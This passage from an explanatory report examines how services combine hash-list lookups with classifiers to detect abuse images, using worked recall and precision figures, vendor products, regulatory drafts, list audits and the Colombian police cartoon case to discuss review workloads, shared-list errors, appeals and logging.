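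Flagging an upload only when both the lookup and the classifier flag it lowers recall to *r*₁*r*₂, or 68%, but wrongly flags only about one harmless upload every hundred days. This rule can't catch novel material, so it is mainly useful for removing false matches from a lookup with a loose match threshold. If the hypothetical classifier had checked the files that Amazon's scan flagged, it would have kept about 3,900 of the 4,376 true matches and 1,100 of the false ones, raising precision from 0.4% to 78%. This assumes that the classifier was no more likely to wrongly flag the falsely matched files than other harmless files.

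### When both filters miss the same images

The formula for combined recall holds only if the classifier does as well on the images that the lookup missed as on the ones it found. More generally,

R = r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂′

where *r*₂′ is the classifier's recall on the images that the lookup missed. In the example, 20 of those 24 images are novel and the other four are known images that failed to match, perhaps because somebody had altered them. A classifier trained on past cases may well find novel images harder. Suppose it catches 78 of the 80 known images but only 12 of the 20 novel ones. Its overall recall is still 90%, but it now adds about 16 images instead of 22, and the combined recall drops to 92%.

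The combined recall in this example lies between 90% and 100%. It is 90% if all ten of the classifier's misses are among the lookup's 24, and 100% if none of them are. For newly generated images, *r*₁ is zero and the combination does no better than the classifier alone.

### Blocking, reviewing and reporting

If the service automatically blocks every upload that matches the list, ten users a day will have a harmless picture blocked, compared with 10,000 if it blocks everything the classifier flags. Reports to the authorities need more care than blocking, since even ten false reports a day would put more than 3,600 innocent people a year under suspicion. One person spending 30 seconds on each match could check all 86 in about 43 minutes.

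At the same pace, checking the unmatched uploads that the classifier flags would take about 84 hours a day. People can't look at such material for a whole shift. When the outsourcing company Concentrix (2024) audited NCMEC's hash list, its moderators spent 40–65% of their working week reviewing content. At that rate, with eight-hour shifts, the service would need 16 to 26 reviewers on duty every day.

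Ranking the flags can reduce the load on reviewers. Google's Content Safety API, a classifier it offers to other companies, gives each image a priority for review instead of a verdict. OpenAI advises developers to have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals. This is realistic, but reviewers won't see abusive uploads that get middling scores.

Some lookups also need a person to check the result. The *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, which cover intimate images shared without consent, distinguish between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is verified if someone had determined that the image was abusive before its hash was added to the database. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service should review the upload. If the match is perceptual, the service should review a match again after changing its matching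 settings. Later matches to the same hash can lead straight to removal. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images.

Ofcom's planned rules on novel CSAM apply only to large platforms and publicly shared content. They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The planned bans for people who share CSAM have exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they didn't want. Without such exceptions, someone could get an enemy banned by sending them abuse images. Even a correct match doesn't show who is to blame for an image being in an account.

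### Products that offer both

Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service, lets customers add lists of banned words and phrases to its classifiers. If a text contains a listed term, the service can stop and return only the match, or also run the classifiers and return their severity grades. It reports the matching entry separately from the grades, so the customer can choose how to combine them. Edits to a list usually take effect within five minutes. A customer's lists can hold 10,000 entries in total, each up to 128 characters, which is enough for a slur or a slogan but too short for most jailbreaks.

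Microsoft's sample list includes the word "bleed", which would match a question about how to stop a nose bleed. The violence classifier would presumably grade that question as safe, but a customer who chose to stop at the first match would never see the grade.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar combination called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Its guide *Create your guardrail* describes an exact-match word filter alongside classifiers for six categories, one of which covers jailbreaks and other prompt attacks. Customers can add custom entries of up to three words and set each one to block the text or only report that it appeared, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The classifiers assign one of four confidence levels, from none to high. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the weakest active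 setting blocks only high-confidence detections, while the strongest also blocks low-confidence ones.

These lists contain words, not fingerprints of files. Coop, ROOST's free moderation software, also works with images. It compares uploads with hash lists using Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, an open-source program from Meta, and can run Google's classifier on images that match nothing. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)* explains that hash matches, classifier flags, user reports and moderators' own referrals all go to one review queue. A platform can send high-confidence classifier flags directly to that queue or have someone sort them first. A moderator then labels each file and submits the report, so matches and flags are not reported automatically.

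ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)* describes a match with a verified list as a stronger signal than a classifier's result, and says that matching is reliable even for slightly modified files. The claim about modified files can hold only for pictures, for which Coop uses the perceptual hash PDQ. Coop uses MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos, so an altered copy of a known video would have to reach the queue another way, such as through a user report.

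When Coop queues an item, it also collects everything else the same user has posted on the platform, so the moderator has context and NCMEC gets one full report instead of several partial ones. But after a false match, a moderator would look through an innocent person's pictures, much as Google's employees went through the San Francisco father's family photos.

According to ROOST's *User Guide*, Coop's rules can combine several conditions and then either act automatically or send the item to a person. An operator could therefore block items automatically when both methods flag them and have people review the rest. Such rules are easy to get wrong. ROOST has planned a "shadow mode" for Osprey, Coop's companion tool, that would let operators test rules before they affect anybody.

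### From a flag to a list entry

A classifier can also help build the list. Google's classifiers look for previously unidentified abuse images, and specialists check what they find. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains that hashes of confirmed images are then added to the set used to detect known material. Google also shares millions of hashes through NCMEC's database so that other companies can recognise the same images.

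The gain is large because finding a novel image takes a lot of work. In the example, reviewers look at 464 flagged uploads for each abusive one. Once the image is on the list, the lookup finds 95% of later copies without anyone having to search for them again. A classifier alone would probably give all the copies similar scores, so if it missed the image once, it would tend to keep missing it. With a list, one detection or user report is enough for the lookup to catch most later copies. In 2022, about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known CSAM, according to Jasper.

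The list can also miss the same kinds of images as the classifier. OpenAI's classifier missed images of Black children more often than other images, so a list built from its detections would probably contain too few of them. The lookup and the classifier would then tend to miss the same images, and their combined recall would be lower than the formula predicts. Hotlines' own searches are valuable partly because they don't depend on what a company's classifier flags.

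### The Colombian police cartoon

A mistaken entry affects every later copy too. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes one such case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A Facebook user posted a drawing, in the style of the Colombian police crest, of officers beating a person on the ground. A human reviewer mistakenly added the drawing to a list of images linked to criminal organisations. Meta's software then removed copies from across the platform, including this user's, which had been up for 16 months.

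Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. Each successful appeal restored a post, but the cartoon stayed on the list until the Board took up the case. The Colombian user lost the appeal because Meta decided the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta later accepted that this decision was also wrong.

Meta had safeguards against such mistakes. Two reviewers had to agree before an image could be added to this list, and the successful appeals had alerted an engineering team. A month later, Meta still hadn't removed the entry. Requiring two reviewers has the same weakness as combining two filters, because both can make the same mistake. Two people with the same training and instructions may well misread a cartoon in the same way. If each wrongly approves 1% of harmless images for the list, both will approve only 0.01% if they err independently, but more if they tend to make the same mistakes.

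Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes several remedies. Some teams use an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals so staff can review it again. Images that turn out to be harmless go on an "ignore" list, which protects later copies from removal. For some established lists, staff pick out entries with many appeals within 48 hours.

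These remedies would work less well for a list that many companies share, because each company receives only its own users' appeals. If 50 companies had shared the cartoon's hash, each might have received about four of the 210 successful appeals, perhaps too few to set off any alarm.

### How accurate are the shared lists?

The best evidence suggests that lists of known abuse images can contain very few errors. In late 2023, Concentrix had two moderators independently review each of the 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's own list. They raised 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the American legal definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in the last two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

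However, the nine moderators made more than a million assessments in eight weeks. If they worked eight-hour days, they had about four to six seconds of viewing time per assessment, and 60% of the items were videos. That may be enough to confirm an obvious case, but it is very little time to judge whether someone is 17 or 19.

The audit also seems to have covered only the list that NCMEC compiles itself. Companies share their own hashes through a separate NCMEC platform, and Google says it supplied about 74% of those. If Google's reviewers misunderstand something, the resulting errors could spread to every company that uses the hashes without checking them. Jasper says Google reviews each hash it gets from others before using it, which a small company could hardly afford to do.

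A low proportion of wrong entries doesn't guarantee a low proportion of wrong matches either, because people may upload a harmless picture far more often than an illegal one. If people had uploaded each of the 59 exceptions a thousand times as often as a typical correct entry, the exceptions would have caused about a tenth of all matches.

### When the two results disagree

In the example, about 18 uploads a day match the list but don't trigger the classifier, and only 43% of them are abusive. That rate is low enough to justify having a person check each one before the service does anything irreversible, and checking 18 pictures a day takes very little work.

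If the reviewer finds a harmless picture, either the list probably contains a mistake or the hash function probably confused two different pictures. Most companies hold only the hash of the listed image, so they can't compare the two pictures. The draft British code therefore treats a reviewer's verdict on a perceptual match as grounds for removing the entry only if the two hashes are identical. If they are merely close, the entry may be correct and the threshold too loose.

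A novel image isn't expected to match a stored fingerprint, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the classifier's flag is wrong. Flags without a match still need review because nearly all of them are false alarms.

Agreement between lookup and a classifier can also mislead. Suppose Google had added one of the San Francisco father's medical photographs to its fingerprint list after its reviewers wrongly confirmed the flag. Any later copy would match the list and trigger the classifier. The match would look like independent evidence, but it would come from the original mistake.

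### Appeals and logs

Google rejected the San Francisco father's appeal within days and gave no further explanation, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Jasper later wrote that Google would let users submit documents from independent professionals and was working on giving more detailed reasons for suspensions.

An appeal is of little use if the reviewer is likely to repeat the mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that AI often handles the appeals too. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Oversight Board has raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans.

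Without human review, a fault can affect thousands of users before anyone notices. Washenko (2026) reported in July, in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, that the bug may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans from May 2026 onwards. The Hungarian site PCWPlus reported, in *A Discord AI-ja tévedésből rakott ki 8000 felhasználót, bocsánatot kérnek*, that the system had been flagging harmless pictures, including ones of tables and chessboards.

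A service can undo this kind of damage only if it knows which decisions the fault caused. After the Board took up the cartoon case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them. Such decisions are much easier to find if a log records the matching entry, the classifier's score and the reviewer's verdict for each one. ROOST advertises a complete log of decisions in *Coop*, which also keeps a copy of each report to NCMEC. Logs can create privacy problems, though. If a Bedrock customer turns on logging of model use, the logs include everything the guardrails block, in plain text.

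The draft British code also calls for services to record in writing how they balanced precision against recall, and to review their matching performance at least every six months.

### Measuring the combination

Published comparisons of a combined lookup and classifier against either one alone are hard to find. Anthropic and others have counted detections by each method, but recall can't be calculated from those counts. Researchers have measured other combinations, such as Anthropic's probe with a second classifier and BloomScrub's lookup with a rewriting model.

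The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish how often harmless items end up on its lists, broken down by policy. Meta declined, arguing that figures for individual lists would give an incomplete picture of the whole system because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That argument supports publishing figures for the whole system too, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the list figures, given that the cartoon stayed on its list through 210 successful appeals.

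With little extra work, a service could estimate its classifier's recall on known images by running it on confirmed matches. In the example, the classifier would flag about 68 of the 76. Its recall on novel images may be lower, but this test would at least show if the classifier had stopped working. A service can't run the test if it skips the classifier whenever an image matches the list.
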